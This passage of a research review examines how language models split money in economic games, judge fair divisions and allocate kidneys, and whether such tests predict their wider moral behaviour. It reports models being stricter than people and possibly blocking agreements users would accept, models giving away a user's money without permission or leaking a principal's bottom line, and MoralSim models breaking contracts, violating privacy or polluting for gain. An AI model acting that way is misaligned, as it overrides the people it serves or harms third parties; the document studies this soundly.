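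Models' training data also includes the human averages that researchers compare them with. In one reasoning text, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that proposers in real experiments often offer 30 to 50 per cent and that the instructions pushed towards 1 rupee, then went back and forth before settling on 5 rupees out of 20.

### The reference group decides the verdict

Polachek and colleagues classify GPT-5.1's average offer of 45 per cent as higher than people's because it is more than twice the villagers' 19 per cent. However, it is only five points above the 40 per cent average that Oosterbeek and colleagues report. Opus 4.1's 20 per cent is close to the villagers' offer but half of Oosterbeek and colleagues' average. A researcher could therefore make GPT-5.1 look unusually generous, or Opus 4.1 unusually selfish, by choosing the reference group.

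The villagers are the better comparison for these answers because they read the same advice. That advice led them to offer a fifth, but GPT-5.1 still offered close to half. A researcher would have to run GPT-5.1 again without the advice to compare it with the 40 per cent average.

Adding the sentence about acting human raised Opus 4.1's average to roughly 40 per cent. The model therefore matches the villagers with one wording and the published average with another, which makes the choice between them even more awkward.

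Neuman and colleagues' ultimatum game gives some weak evidence of how these models behave without the advice. Claude Opus 4.1 offered $45 out of $100, and GPT-5 offered $30. If the versions are the same, the advice more than halved Opus's offer, much as it seems to have halved people's, while GPT-5 offered more with the advice than without it. But Neuman and colleagues report only one answer per model, and the doubts about the version names make the comparison even less reliable.

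How researchers average the human data also matters a little. Of the 458 villagers who made offers, 201 divided 20 rupees and only 24 divided 20,000. People offered the largest shares when the stake was smallest, so the 19 per cent average is weighted towards the most generous offers. Counting each stake equally, as the models' averages nearly do, lowers the villagers' average to about 17 per cent. This hardly changes the conclusion about GPT-5.1, but it widens the gap between Opus 4.1 and the villagers from one percentage point to three.

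### The same questions for people and models

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, avoided much of this trouble by pairing every simulated participant with a real one. They started from an experiment in which 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada, had each judged ten divisions of treasure among four pirates. Each model then answered the same 150 sequences of ten questions, with its earlier answers in a sequence still in the conversation, giving 1,500 answers per model.

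Each treasure in these tasks contains ten items, such as a trophy and a jacket, and each pirate values them differently, so the tasks differ from money splits between two people. The participant receives a bundle and judges it, which is closer to a responder's position than a dictator's. In one example, the participant values the whole treasure at $236 and their bundle at $73, which is more than a proportional share of one quarter, or $59.

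The researchers chose divisions that met standards of different strictness:

- In an envy-free division, nobody prefers another person's bundle.
- In a proportional division, everyone gets at least a quarter of the total value, as they see it.
- In a maximin division, everyone gets at least as much as they could guarantee by sorting the items into four bundles and receiving the worst one.
- In a division that is envy-free up to one item, any envy would disappear if one item were removed from the bundle that causes it.

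Some participants said whether their share was acceptable, and others chose whether to keep their bundle or swap it. The researchers counted "acceptable" and "no swap" as judgements that the share was fair. The table shows how often people and models made that judgement. For the maximin and one-item standards, the researchers used only divisions that gave the participant less than the stricter standard required.

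| Participant | Envy-free (%) | Proportional (%) | Maximin (%) | Envy-free up to one item (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 | 66.3 | 46.0 | 39.2 |
| Phi-4 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 19.3 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.2 | 40.7 | 12.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.2 | 55.3 | 7.0 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 81.7 | 58.3 | 42.0 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.8 | 52.7 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.3 | 48.0 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
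| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0 | 47.3 | 0.7 | 4.2 |

People and models rank the standards in broadly the same order, but most of the models distinguish between them much more sharply. People accepted a maximin share almost half the time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the study, almost never did, yet it accepted every envy-free division. Han and colleagues warn that such strictness could cause problems in practice, because an exactly fair division of indivisible goods often doesn't exist. A model that accepts only exactly fair divisions could block agreements that the people it represents would have accepted.

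In this experiment, however, a participant can call a share unacceptable without losing it, whereas a responder who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game gets nothing. GPT-5.6 Terra might call a maximin share unacceptable and still take it if the alternative were no treasure.

The human answers also depended heavily on the question. When all the bundles were visible, people judged 73 per cent of shares fair when asked whether the shares were acceptable, but only 31 per cent when asked whether they wanted to swap. DeepSeek-R1's figure rose from 25 to 46 per cent. It therefore seemed far stricter than people on the first question but more lenient on the second.

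In one version with swaps, participants could see what the other pirates thought of each bundle. When a swap would benefit both sides, people made it 47.5 per cent of the time and the models 80 to 85 per cent. When a swap would benefit only the participant, people made it 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 99 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 35 per cent. When a swap would help someone else at the participant's expense, people made it 17 per cent of the time and six of the seven models never did.

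Han and colleagues take those selfless swaps as a sign of human concern for others. The percentages suggest that only 41 questions offered such a swap, so the human figure is based on about seven choices. Some of these may have been mistakes, because participants had to compare a long list of valuations.

### Agreement with individuals

Pairing showed how often a model gave the same answer as its human partner. The rate ranged from 55 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 67 per cent for Phi-4, a small model, and was 61 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Models agreed with people most often when the bundle was very large or very small, as people did with each other.

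This measure can give a higher score to a model that doesn't reproduce the variety in human answers. Suppose 75 of 100 people accept a bundle. A model that always accepts it agrees with 75 per cent of them. A model that accepts it at random 75 per cent of the time has the same mix of answers as the people, but agrees with a randomly chosen person only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

In this study, the models' ranking depends on whether they are compared with people as a group or as individuals. DeepSeek-70B's acceptance rates in the table are all within about eight percentage points of people's. Phi-4's are up to 27 points away, but it agreed with individual people more often, 67 per cent of the time compared with 63 per cent for DeepSeek-70B. DeepSeek-70B would therefore be better for estimating how many people accept a given kind of division, and Phi-4 for guessing a particular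 person's answer.

Han and colleagues also tried to make two models answer more like people by fine-tuning them, or training them further on a small set of examples. They used 1,190 of the human answers for training and tested the models on the other 310, which came from different scenarios. For comparison, they calculated that guessing the most common human answer to each test question would be right 81.4 per cent of the time.

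Phi-4's agreement with the human answers rose from 46.0 to 72.8 per cent, but the model now answered yes every time it was asked whether a share was acceptable with all the bundles visible. Those answers matched 79.5 per cent of the human answers when participants knew only their own valuations, and 64.2 per cent when they also had information about other people's. Gemma 3's agreement fell from 55.7 to 49.7 per cent overall, and from 70.1 to 16.4 per cent on one set of swap questions.

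The researchers conclude that the models copied common answers instead of learning how people judge fairness, and that the available human data are too few. Running the models at a temperature of zero may have contributed to Phi-4's uniform answers, because a model that had correctly learned that 75 per cent of people accept a bundle would still accept it every time. But temperature can't fully explain the uniformity. Guessing the most common answer to each question scored higher than always saying yes, so Phi-4 must have accepted some bundles that most people turned down.

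### Money a model cannot keep

People and models are in different positions even when they answer identical questions. In the wording of the rupee prompt, Polachek and colleagues retained the original promise that the participant would receive the earnings in cash, in private, after the experiment. This was true for the villagers, but the models had no real incentive.

When even the experimenter can't tell who gave what, people give about half as much as they otherwise would, so some human generosity is a response to being watched. Researchers can't create a comparable condition for a model, because they record every answer it gives. They can tell the model that nobody will see its choice, but this only tests how it responds to the claim.

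These differences affect which human figure is the right benchmark. If people give 28 per cent in a dictator experiment without privacy and 14 per cent in one with full privacy, a model that gives 20 per cent is less generous than people in the first experiment and more generous than people in the second. Neither experiment is obviously the right comparison, because the model's answers are visible, which favours the first, but it has no reputation to protect within the game, which favours the second.

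Most human benchmarks come from paid participants, while language models receive no payment. In Forsythe and colleagues' ultimatum games, results were less dependable when participants weren't paid. A difference between a model and a human average could therefore reflect the lack of payment as much as a difference in moral outlook.

The villagers almost stopped rejecting offers as the stakes rose, which shows how much a real cost can matter. A responder offered 10 per cent of the largest stake would have lost 2,000 rupees, or about 160 hours' wages, by refusing. A model loses nothing by refusing, whether its prompt sets the stake at 20 rupees or 20,000.

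Researchers can measure the effect of payment by giving the same prompt to the model, to people who keep what they win, and to people who only imagine the money. Suppose the model and the unpaid people both give 40 per cent, while the paid people give 28. The model would then differ from the paid people by 12 points, the same difference that payment makes among people. If the unpaid people also gave 28, payment would not explain why the model gave more.

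## Deciding what counts as a good split

A researcher may know that a model gives 40 per cent of the stake, and that people give less, without knowing whether the model behaved well. Neither game's rules make one split better than another, and the prediction of what a self-interested player would do isn't a moral standard either. Hosseini and Khanna note that no principle of fairness is universally accepted, so anyone who scores splits has to choose a standard and defend it.

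### What could make a split good

Equal payoffs are the obvious standard when neither player has earned the money, but they work badly for judging responders. If a responder refuses $45 out of $100, both players get nothing. Their payoffs are then equal, so a score based only on the payoff gap would favour the refusal.

Scoring by the largest total avoids that mistake, because a refusal destroys $100. But it can rank splits in a dictator game only if the researcher multiplies the gift, because otherwise the total never changes. When Zhang and colleagues quadrupled the gift, giving $20 equalised the payoffs. By this standard, that gift wastes $240, because giving away all $100 would produce $400, all of it for the recipient.

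Other standards depend on how the players got the money. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) defines three fairness ideals for an outsider who can move earnings from one worker to another. An egalitarian equalises the earnings whatever caused the gap, and a libertarian leaves them unchanged. A meritocrat equalises them if the gap came from luck, and moves less money the more the gap came from merit.

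The outsider may not know whether the winner won through better work or luck. *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022) models this case. Suppose a meritocrat thinks the worse worker deserves 20 per cent of the prize and the better worker 80 per cent. If she is sure that the better worker won, she moves 20 per cent to the loser, and if a coin toss decided, she moves half. If she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the better worker lost, she moves the weighted average, 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 35 per cent.

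In an ordinary dictator game, the dictator has the money by luck, so egalitarians and meritocrats both recommend giving half. A libertarian who regards the money as the dictator's property has no objection to giving nothing, so a gift of zero can come from principle as well as greed. Need could justify giving more than half, for example if the recipient can't pay her rent. To score splits by need or effort, a researcher has to include the relevant facts in the scenario, and the right answer changes with those facts.

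Closeness to human behaviour is a useful standard in practice, because a model that divides money as people do will rarely surprise the people it deals with. But it is a weak moral standard, because about a third of people give nothing when they play the dictator game as the dictator, and what counts as human behaviour depends on which group of people is used for comparison.

Loyalty applies only when the model acts for a user. In that case, a good split is one that serves the user, which is the standard Araujo and Uhlig use to estimate forgone earnings.

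### Four offers and three rankings

Suppose four models offer 8, 20, 45 and 68 per cent of the stake in the ultimatum game, and the chance of acceptance is four times the offer, up to 100 per cent. The model that offers 20 per cent then has an 80 per cent chance of keeping 80 per cent of the stake, so its expected earnings are 64 per cent of the stake. The table ranks the offers by distance from an even split, distance from a human mean of 40 per cent, and expected earnings.

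| Offer (%) | Distance from 50 | Distance from 40 | Chance of acceptance (%) | Expected earnings (% of stake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42 (4th) | 32 (4th) | 32 | 29.4 (4th) |
| 20 | 30 (3rd) | 20 (2nd) | 80 | 64 (1st) |
| 45 | 5 (1st) | 5 (1st) | 100 | 55 (2nd) |
| 68 | 18 (2nd) | 28 (3rd) | 100 | 32 (3rd) |

The offer of 20 per cent ranks third, second or first, depending on the standard. Ranking by the largest total would give another order, with the offers of 45 and 68 per cent tied for first because nobody refuses either.

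The ranking by earnings also changes with the acceptance curve. If responders accepted an offer of 20 per cent only half the time, the proposer would earn 40 on average, and that offer would fall below the offer of 45 in the ranking.

The distance scores have a different weakness because they treat offering too much and offering too little as the same error. Offers of 32 and 68 per cent are both 18 points from half, although the first proposer keeps most of the money and the second gives most of it away.

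A researcher who chooses the standard after seeing the offers can more or less choose which model scores best, so the standard is worth writing down before the first run.

### What people expect of a model

A researcher can compare models with what people approve of instead of what people do. For *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Paweł Niszczota and Elia Antoniou collected such judgements from 1,153 people in the United Kingdom and 1,505 in the United States. Both samples were meant to represent the national population.

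The British participants rated all eleven whole-pound ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Half read that a person made the choice, and the rest read that the person had delegated it to a language model. The Americans rated how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer in a $10 ultimatum game. They read about a game between two people, a model making an offer to a person, or a model responding to a person's offer.

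Participants chose among four answers, from "very socially inappropriate" (scored −1) to "very socially appropriate" (scored 1). They earned a bonus if their answer to a randomly chosen item matched the most common answer. This method, which the economists Krupka and Weber developed, encourages people to report the shared norm instead of their own view. But the instructions also asked for truthful personal opinions, so the ratings may reflect both.

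The table gives average ratings for seven of the eleven amounts, calculated from the regression coefficients in the paper.

| Amount for the other player (out of 10) | Person gives it | Model gives it | Person rejects a person's offer | Model rejects a person's offer | Person rejects a model's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | −0.85 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 2 | −0.42 | −0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
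| 4 | 0.18 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.58 | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.47 | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.18 | −0.56 | −0.54 | −0.41 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | −0.58 | −0.59 | −0.41 |

Participants rated an even split highest for both people and models, but they judged models more harshly than people for every gift up to £7. They rated a £4 gift as slightly appropriate from a person and slightly inappropriate from a model.

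These norms are also stricter than human behaviour. Human dictators give about 28 per cent on average, yet participants rated a £3 gift negatively, at about −0.15 when it came from a person and −0.33 when it came from a model. A model that copied the human average would therefore give less than people say they expect of it.

Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people want models to be neither ungenerous nor too generous. They have direct evidence that people don't want models to be stingy, but their evidence about excessive generosity is weaker because it comes from ratings of rejections. Participants thought it less inappropriate to reject an $8 offer when a model had made it (−0.41) than when a person had (−0.56), though on average they still thought the responder should accept.

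The dictator ratings don't show the same objection. Nearly twice as many participants considered giving away the whole £10 most appropriate for a model as for a person. The wording may explain this. The dictator game's instructions said that the model itself "gets" whatever it keeps, while the ultimatum game's instructions listed the amounts that the person behind the model would receive. Participants may have seen no harm in a model giving up money it can't use, but some harm in it giving up someone else's money.

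The participants broadly accepted models that reject unfair offers. They rated the rejection of a $2 offer at 0.23 for a model and 0.32 for a person, and none of the eleven differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A small difference could still exist. Both samples came from rich Western countries, and the researchers call for replications elsewhere.

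### What a published score takes for granted

*AI and Ethical Decisions*, an article in the journal *Oikonomia*, proposes a set of "ethical alignment metrics" for the two games. Eight models, all now dated, chose among payoff pairs labelled A to D. People at a conference at a pontifical university in Rome were given the same questions, and 39 of them filled in the test correctly.

The main metric is a number, p, that places each player on a scale of four motives. The scale runs from self-interest through concern for the total and inequality aversion to altruism, and values in between stand for mixtures. For each value of p, the researchers worked out which answers such a player would give, then looked for the value that matched the most of the player's actual answers.

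The order of the motives is itself a moral standard. It ranks equality above the largest total, while a utilitarian, who judges acts by their total benefit, would do the opposite. It ranks altruism, the willingness to sacrifice one's own payoff for others, highest. A player at the top of the scale would presumably give away more than half, although the British participants preferred an even split. The scale leaves out loyalty, so a model that protects its user's money looks selfish.

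The labels are debatable too. The article describes OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 0.28, as dominated by self-interest. But if the four motives sit at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, that score is much closer to concern for the total (0.33) than to self-interest (0).

A further rule counts a result as valid only if one value of p matches at least two-thirds of the answers, which assumes that the four motives cover every reasonable way to play. A model that divided money by need or desert might fail to match and be excluded, or match by accident and get a misleading score. The same could happen to a model that habitually chose one label. In *General Social Agents* (2025), a model without special instructions strongly favoured the option called "Right" in nearly all of six dictator choices, while people's choices were more balanced. If the label caused that pattern, a scoring rule like this one could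 give the model a moral profile based on its preference for a label.

The last metric compares each model's estimated distribution of p with that of the 39 people, who were conference attendees in Rome. It measures the area between the two curves, from 0 for identical curves to 2 for curves that don't overlap. The standard is therefore closeness to human behaviour, as represented by these attendees.

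The two metrics rank the models differently. Meta's Llama 3.3 had the highest p, at 0.71, followed by GPT-4o at 0.53, while the human distribution peaked at 0.64. But GPT-4o was closest to people overall, with a distance of 0.45 against Llama's 0.47. That gap is tiny, but the metrics also differ in principle, because more altruism always raises a model's p but can make the model less like people.

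The article also concludes that reasoning models are less selfish, but it misclassifies the models. It counts Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o as reasoning models and leaves out DeepSeek-R1, which, like o4-mini, was built to reason at length before answering. With the labels corrected, the reasoning models score lower than GPT-4o and Llama, in line with Li and Shirado's finding that reasoning reduces giving.

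### Giving away someone else's money

Most of these standards count a generous split in the model's favour. But when the money belongs to a user, one can object that the model has no right to be generous with it.

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, gives this objection some force. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) explain that a human agent owes a duty of loyalty to the principal, the person she acts for, and must do everything in that role for the principal's benefit. If she may spend $100 on a delivery and spends $150, she may have to pay the difference herself. By analogy, a model that offers $68 when $45 would certainly succeed has spent $23 of the user's money without permission. Riedl and Desai caution that software isn't a human agent, and courts can't fine a model, but they argue that developers should build loyalty into agents that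 trade on a user's behalf.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, turn loyalty into a test. Their benchmark puts models in conversations with someone whose interests conflict with the user's. In one example, a seller asks $15,000 for a car and privately won't take less than $12,000. A model that agrees to $11,500 under pressure fails, and so does one that reveals the minimum or hints that the seller is in a hurry. A score based on equal gains might reward some of the same concessions. (Li works for Pine AI, a company that sells agents for disputes such as bill negotiation, so it has a commercial interest in this standard.)

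The reply is that a duty to one person doesn't cancel what the model owes to everyone else. Agency law already limits that duty, since a principal can't authorise an agent to break the law. Even Li and Shi's benchmark penalises a model that reveals a third party's confidential information. In the document that sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have, Anthropic similarly says that Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, but "without representing their interests".

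These limits mostly concern how a model treats the other party. They rule out lying to a responder about the size of the stake, but they don't require the model to offer him half. A stronger duty to share exists only if the responder has a claim to the money. If the $100 is the user's salary, he has no claim to it, and any gift to him is charity that only the user can decide on. If someone left the $100 to both of them and the user controls the division, half of it arguably belongs to him. The model's loyalty to the user doesn't entitle her to more than her own share.

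The survey doesn't settle the matter, because its participants judged as onlookers. Niszczota and Antoniou note that people approve of self-driving cars that would sacrifice the driver to save more lives but don't want to own them. People might likewise approve of a model that shares a stranger's money evenly but be annoyed when it does the same with theirs. A useful follow-up would be to survey people who delegated the decision.

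For a user's own money, the objection seems stronger than the reply. The user can still choose to be generous, and a model that is unsure can ask her. In the ultimatum game, the two views differ less than one might expect, because a loyal proposer also has to avoid rejection. Under the acceptance curve used for the four offers, the best offer for the user is 25 per cent, which earns her 75 points. An offer of 45 per cent earns her 20 points less, which she would have to agree to give up for fairness.

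## Checking splits against other moral behaviour

A model that gives away half of $100 may still mislead a business partner or misuse customers' data. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim. If the share given measures generosity or fairness, models that give more should also behave better in other tasks where their choices affect someone. The share also shouldn't vary with something irrelevant, such as a tendency to pick large numbers.

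Economists have been asking the same question about people for longer, and they have often found that the games predict little.

### Dictators outside the laboratory

*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) reports an experiment with 363 people at the London School of Economics. On one day, they played seven games, in which each had to divide £10 as a dictator. On another day that week, the researchers paid them £30 in notes and coins. On the way out, each participant met a research assistant who asked for one of five things: help carrying two boxes, the loan of a phone, or money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research.

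The table shows how well people's decisions in the games matched what they did outside them. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship. Only half of the participants made an ultimatum offer, so the last column is based on fewer people.

| Request | Participants | Correlation with dictator giving | Correlation with ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry boxes | 50 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
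| Lend a phone | 44 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Children's charity | 59 | −0.25 | 0.18 |
| Environmental charity | 73 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Laboratory research | 48 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

None of these ten correlations is significant at the 5 per cent level. Across all the games, one of 48 correlations is significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance alone.

Each group was small, however. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.2 would reach significance less than a third of the time. The three requests for money together are better evidence because they cover 180 people. Their correlation with dictator giving was −0.06.

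The same people were fairly consistent from one game to another. For example, dictator giving and ultimatum offers had a correlation of 0.48. The games therefore measured something stable, but it didn't extend to boxes and charity buckets. Zhang and colleagues' steering of language models also carried over from one game to others, but the human results suggest that its effects may not extend to moral behaviour outside the games.

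The final version of the study is Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), *On the external validity of social preference games*. According to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, the study found one significant correlation out of 40, and none after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers also pooled the results of earlier studies. In the pooled results, 39.7 per cent of the correlations between games and behaviour outside the laboratory were significant, and the average correlation was 0.14, which corresponds to about 2 per cent of the variation between people.

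Some of those earlier studies used the dictator game. One compared the gifts of 487 Ugandan teachers with the share of their contracted hours that they spent teaching, and another checked whether students returned a misdirected letter. Both found that gifts were only weakly related to the other behaviour. The true relationships may be weaker still, since researchers are more likely to write up a positive result than a negative one.

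### Making the game more like the situation

Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, changed the dictator game step by step until it resembled a charity collection. Their 440 participants came from a university subject pool in Barcelona. Some played both the standard game with €5 and a version in which a charity received the gift. Others first earned the €5 by typing sequences of characters. A third group also earned the money, and then an assistant asked them in person for a donation.

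A few days later, the participants left another session with €15 in cash and met a woman collecting for a similar charity. Some weeks later, they got an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded which links they clicked.

| Version of the game | Correlation with donation | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Charity receives the gift | 0.18 | 0.14 |
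| Participant also earns the money | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Assistant also asks in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The correlation of 0.65 is very high for two separate decisions, but by then the game was almost the same as the situation it was used to predict. The correlation shows that people who refuse one charity collector tend to refuse the next. The same version of the game did not predict volunteering.

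The two outside behaviours, donations and interest in volunteering, had a correlation of only 0.02. A game that predicted donations perfectly would therefore have been useless for predicting interest in volunteering. If generosity isn't a single trait in people, a single split may not reveal a model's morals.

### Replies from defenders of the games

One reply is that these games don't need to predict behaviour elsewhere. According to Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, the economist Colin Camerer argued in 2011 that most experimental economists don't regard realism or generalisability as especially important. That is reasonable for an experiment that tests a theory about self-interested players. But it doesn't justify calling a model generous because of how it split money, since that claim also covers behaviour outside the game.

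Armin Falk and James Heckman replied in 2009 that laboratory experiments can investigate most of the suspected problems, such as anonymity or the size of the stake. Wang and Navarro-Martinez's experiment partly supports them, because its largest improvement came when participants earned the money in the laboratory. The participants also completed questionnaires on personality and empathy, and none of the nine scores had a correlation above 0.13 with donations. The standard dictator game predicted donations weakly, but no worse than the usual psychological measures did.

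Another defence of the games is that a single decision is a noisy measure. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, tracked people's helpful acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted behaviour much better once the researchers combined many rounds of play and many helpful acts.

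In the standard formula, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, one round of a game has a reliability of 0.5, and one day's behaviour has a reliability of 0.2. The observed correlation is then 0.5 × √0.1, or about 0.16. Averaging k measurements that each have reliability r gives a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), so averaging seven rounds raises the game's reliability to 0.88 and averaging 14 days raises the behaviour's to 0.78. The observed correlation then rises to 0.41.

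This seems to be the best of the three defences, and it applies to models too. But a researcher has to average over different wordings and tasks, not over repeats of one prompt.

### Contracts, privacy and pollution

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tests how nine models behave when doing the right thing costs them money. Its framework, MoralSim, puts the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game into three business settings, with a neutral version for comparison.

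- Two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them.
- Two rival AI companies can respect their users' privacy or violate it to gain an advantage.
- Two rival makers of a household cleaner can choose a safe process or a cheaper one that harms the environment.

In the prisoner's dilemma about privacy, the model plays the head of one of two companies. If both companies respect privacy, they split the new users evenly. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 per cent of them. If both violate it, watchdogs notice and only 60 new users remain, split evenly. Assuming there would otherwise be 100, a company that violates privacy gets 75 users instead of 50 if its rival respects privacy, and 30 instead of 25 if its rival violates it. Each company therefore gets more users by violating privacy, whatever the other does, but both get more if neither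 violates it than if both do.

Each model played repeated rounds against an opponent that always cooperated or always defected, and could see a record of earlier rounds. In half of the set-ups, the game ended early if the model's earnings fell below a threshold. The moral score is the percentage of rounds in which the model cooperated or, in the public goods game, the average percentage of its money it contributed.

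| Model | Score in the neutral games | Score in the moral settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 7.9 |

Every model behaved better when the prompt gave it a moral reason to, but none did so consistently. All nine are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, and the differences between conditions are more useful.

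All the models cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, partly because a public goods player can contribute a little, while a prisoner's dilemma player has to choose all or nothing. The threat of an early end also lowered every model's score. Most models behaved best towards the business partner and worst when privacy was at stake, even though breaking the contract hurts only the partner and violating privacy hurts users outside the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest that models treat partners better than competitors.

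The opponent mattered most for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Half of the fixed opponents always defected, so a model that copied its opponent's last move would score about 50, close to Claude's 55.8. Some people would call such copying fair, but every refusal to cooperate is scored as a moral failure.

Rewording the prompts changed the scores by only 1.8 points on average, although the researchers checked this with just two models and two set-ups.

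A simple money split lacks most of the factors that changed these scores. It involves no contract, no harm to outsiders, no past dealings between the dictator and the recipient, and no threat to the dictator's survival. The worst the dictator can do is keep money it was free to keep. MoralSim tests whether a model will break a promise or harm a bystander for gain, and a person could well be stingy with a windfall but still refuse to do either.

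### Two rankings of the same models

The nine models ranked in much the same order in the neutral games as in the moral settings, with a rank correlation of about 0.91, calculated from the averages in the table. Results from a bare game can therefore give some information about behaviour in a richer setting. But the games and opponents were the same in both cases, so this comparison resembles Wang and Navarro-Martinez's charity bucket more than it resembles a test of money splits. Some large differences also appeared only in the moral settings, where GPT-4o scored 68.1 and o3-mini scored 46.9, though both scored 20.1 in the neutral games.

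MoralSim has no dictator game, but four of its models also appear in Li and Shirado's study, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | Share given as dictator (%) | MoralSim score in the moral settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | 22.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6 | 15.3 |

The model that gave the most in the dictator game has the highest moral score, and the one that gave the least has the lowest. With only four models, though, a random ordering would match at least this well one time in six. DeepSeek-V3 gave almost as much as GPT-4o when dividing 100 points, so the two would seem equally fair from their splits, but DeepSeek-V3's moral score was only a third as high.

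### When the good cannot be halved

Money is unusual in that a model can always split it equally. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and compared their answers with people's answers in three earlier experiments.

When the patients differed only in age or drinking habits, the models' choices mostly matched those of the human majority, which favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. The models were less reliable when the patients differed only in their number of dependent family members, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even favoured the patient with fewer.

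The models differed more from people when considerations conflicted. In one experiment, 289 people chose between patients who were young or old, drank rarely or frequently, and were otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People generally put age before drinking, but they might choose the older patient if the younger one drank frequently and had also had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the one who rarely drank.

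The models also agreed with people when one patient had the better claim on every count, but differed from them in cases where people had disagreed with each other. The models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours he could work after the transplant, and less to how long he had waited.

A coin toss is the closest thing to splitting a kidney equally, since it gives each patient a 50% chance of getting it. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with a coin toss as an option, and every model chose it significantly less often than people did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less often than people. Offering other ways to express indecision, such as "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

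GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave away about half the money as dictators but seldom gave two patients an equal chance. This may not mean that fairness with money fails to carry over, because the patients differed in age, drinking or dependents, while nothing distinguishes the two players in a dictator game. The models may have treated one patient as having the stronger claim. A fairer test would describe two patients identically and check whether the model tosses the coin or just picks Patient A.

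The finding that models are reluctant to leave things to chance may also be out of date. In the newer patient-choice test in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, models left the choice to chance in more than 80 per cent of cases. Differences in either the models or the tasks could explain the contrast.

Dickerson and colleagues also report that 17.3 per cent of human answers went against the majority, while the figure for the models ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 per cent. This is weaker evidence of a moral difference, because it compares many people with one model asked many times. The researchers reply that people would use such a model this way in practice. The coin-toss comparison doesn't have this problem, because each person could choose the coin.

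They then trained four small models on 3,960 human decisions. This raised the models' accuracy in predicting further decisions from 54–58 per cent to 69–77 per cent. When the training data included coin tosses, the models began to toss coins too, but more than 60 per cent of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice.

The kidney study also measures something different from MoralSim, because the model gives up nothing whichever patient it picks. The most similar money-splitting game is one in which the model divides money between other people. The amount a model gives in a dictator game should better predict whether it will accept a loss to treat someone well.

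### Designing a validation study

A direct test would give the same models both money-splitting games and other moral tasks, then correlate their scores. The main difficulty is getting enough models. With nine, as in MoralSim, a correlation must exceed 0.67 to be significant. The table shows how many independent models a study needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation at the 5 per cent level.

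| True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.14 | 398 |

If splits predict models' behaviour as poorly as they predict people's, the relationship will be too weak to detect in any feasible study, and too weak to be of much use. A study with 44 models is a reasonable compromise. It would very probably detect a correlation of 0.5, and if it observed a correlation of zero, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.3. The models should come from as many developers as possible, because models from the same developer, such as three sizes of Llama, are not independent.

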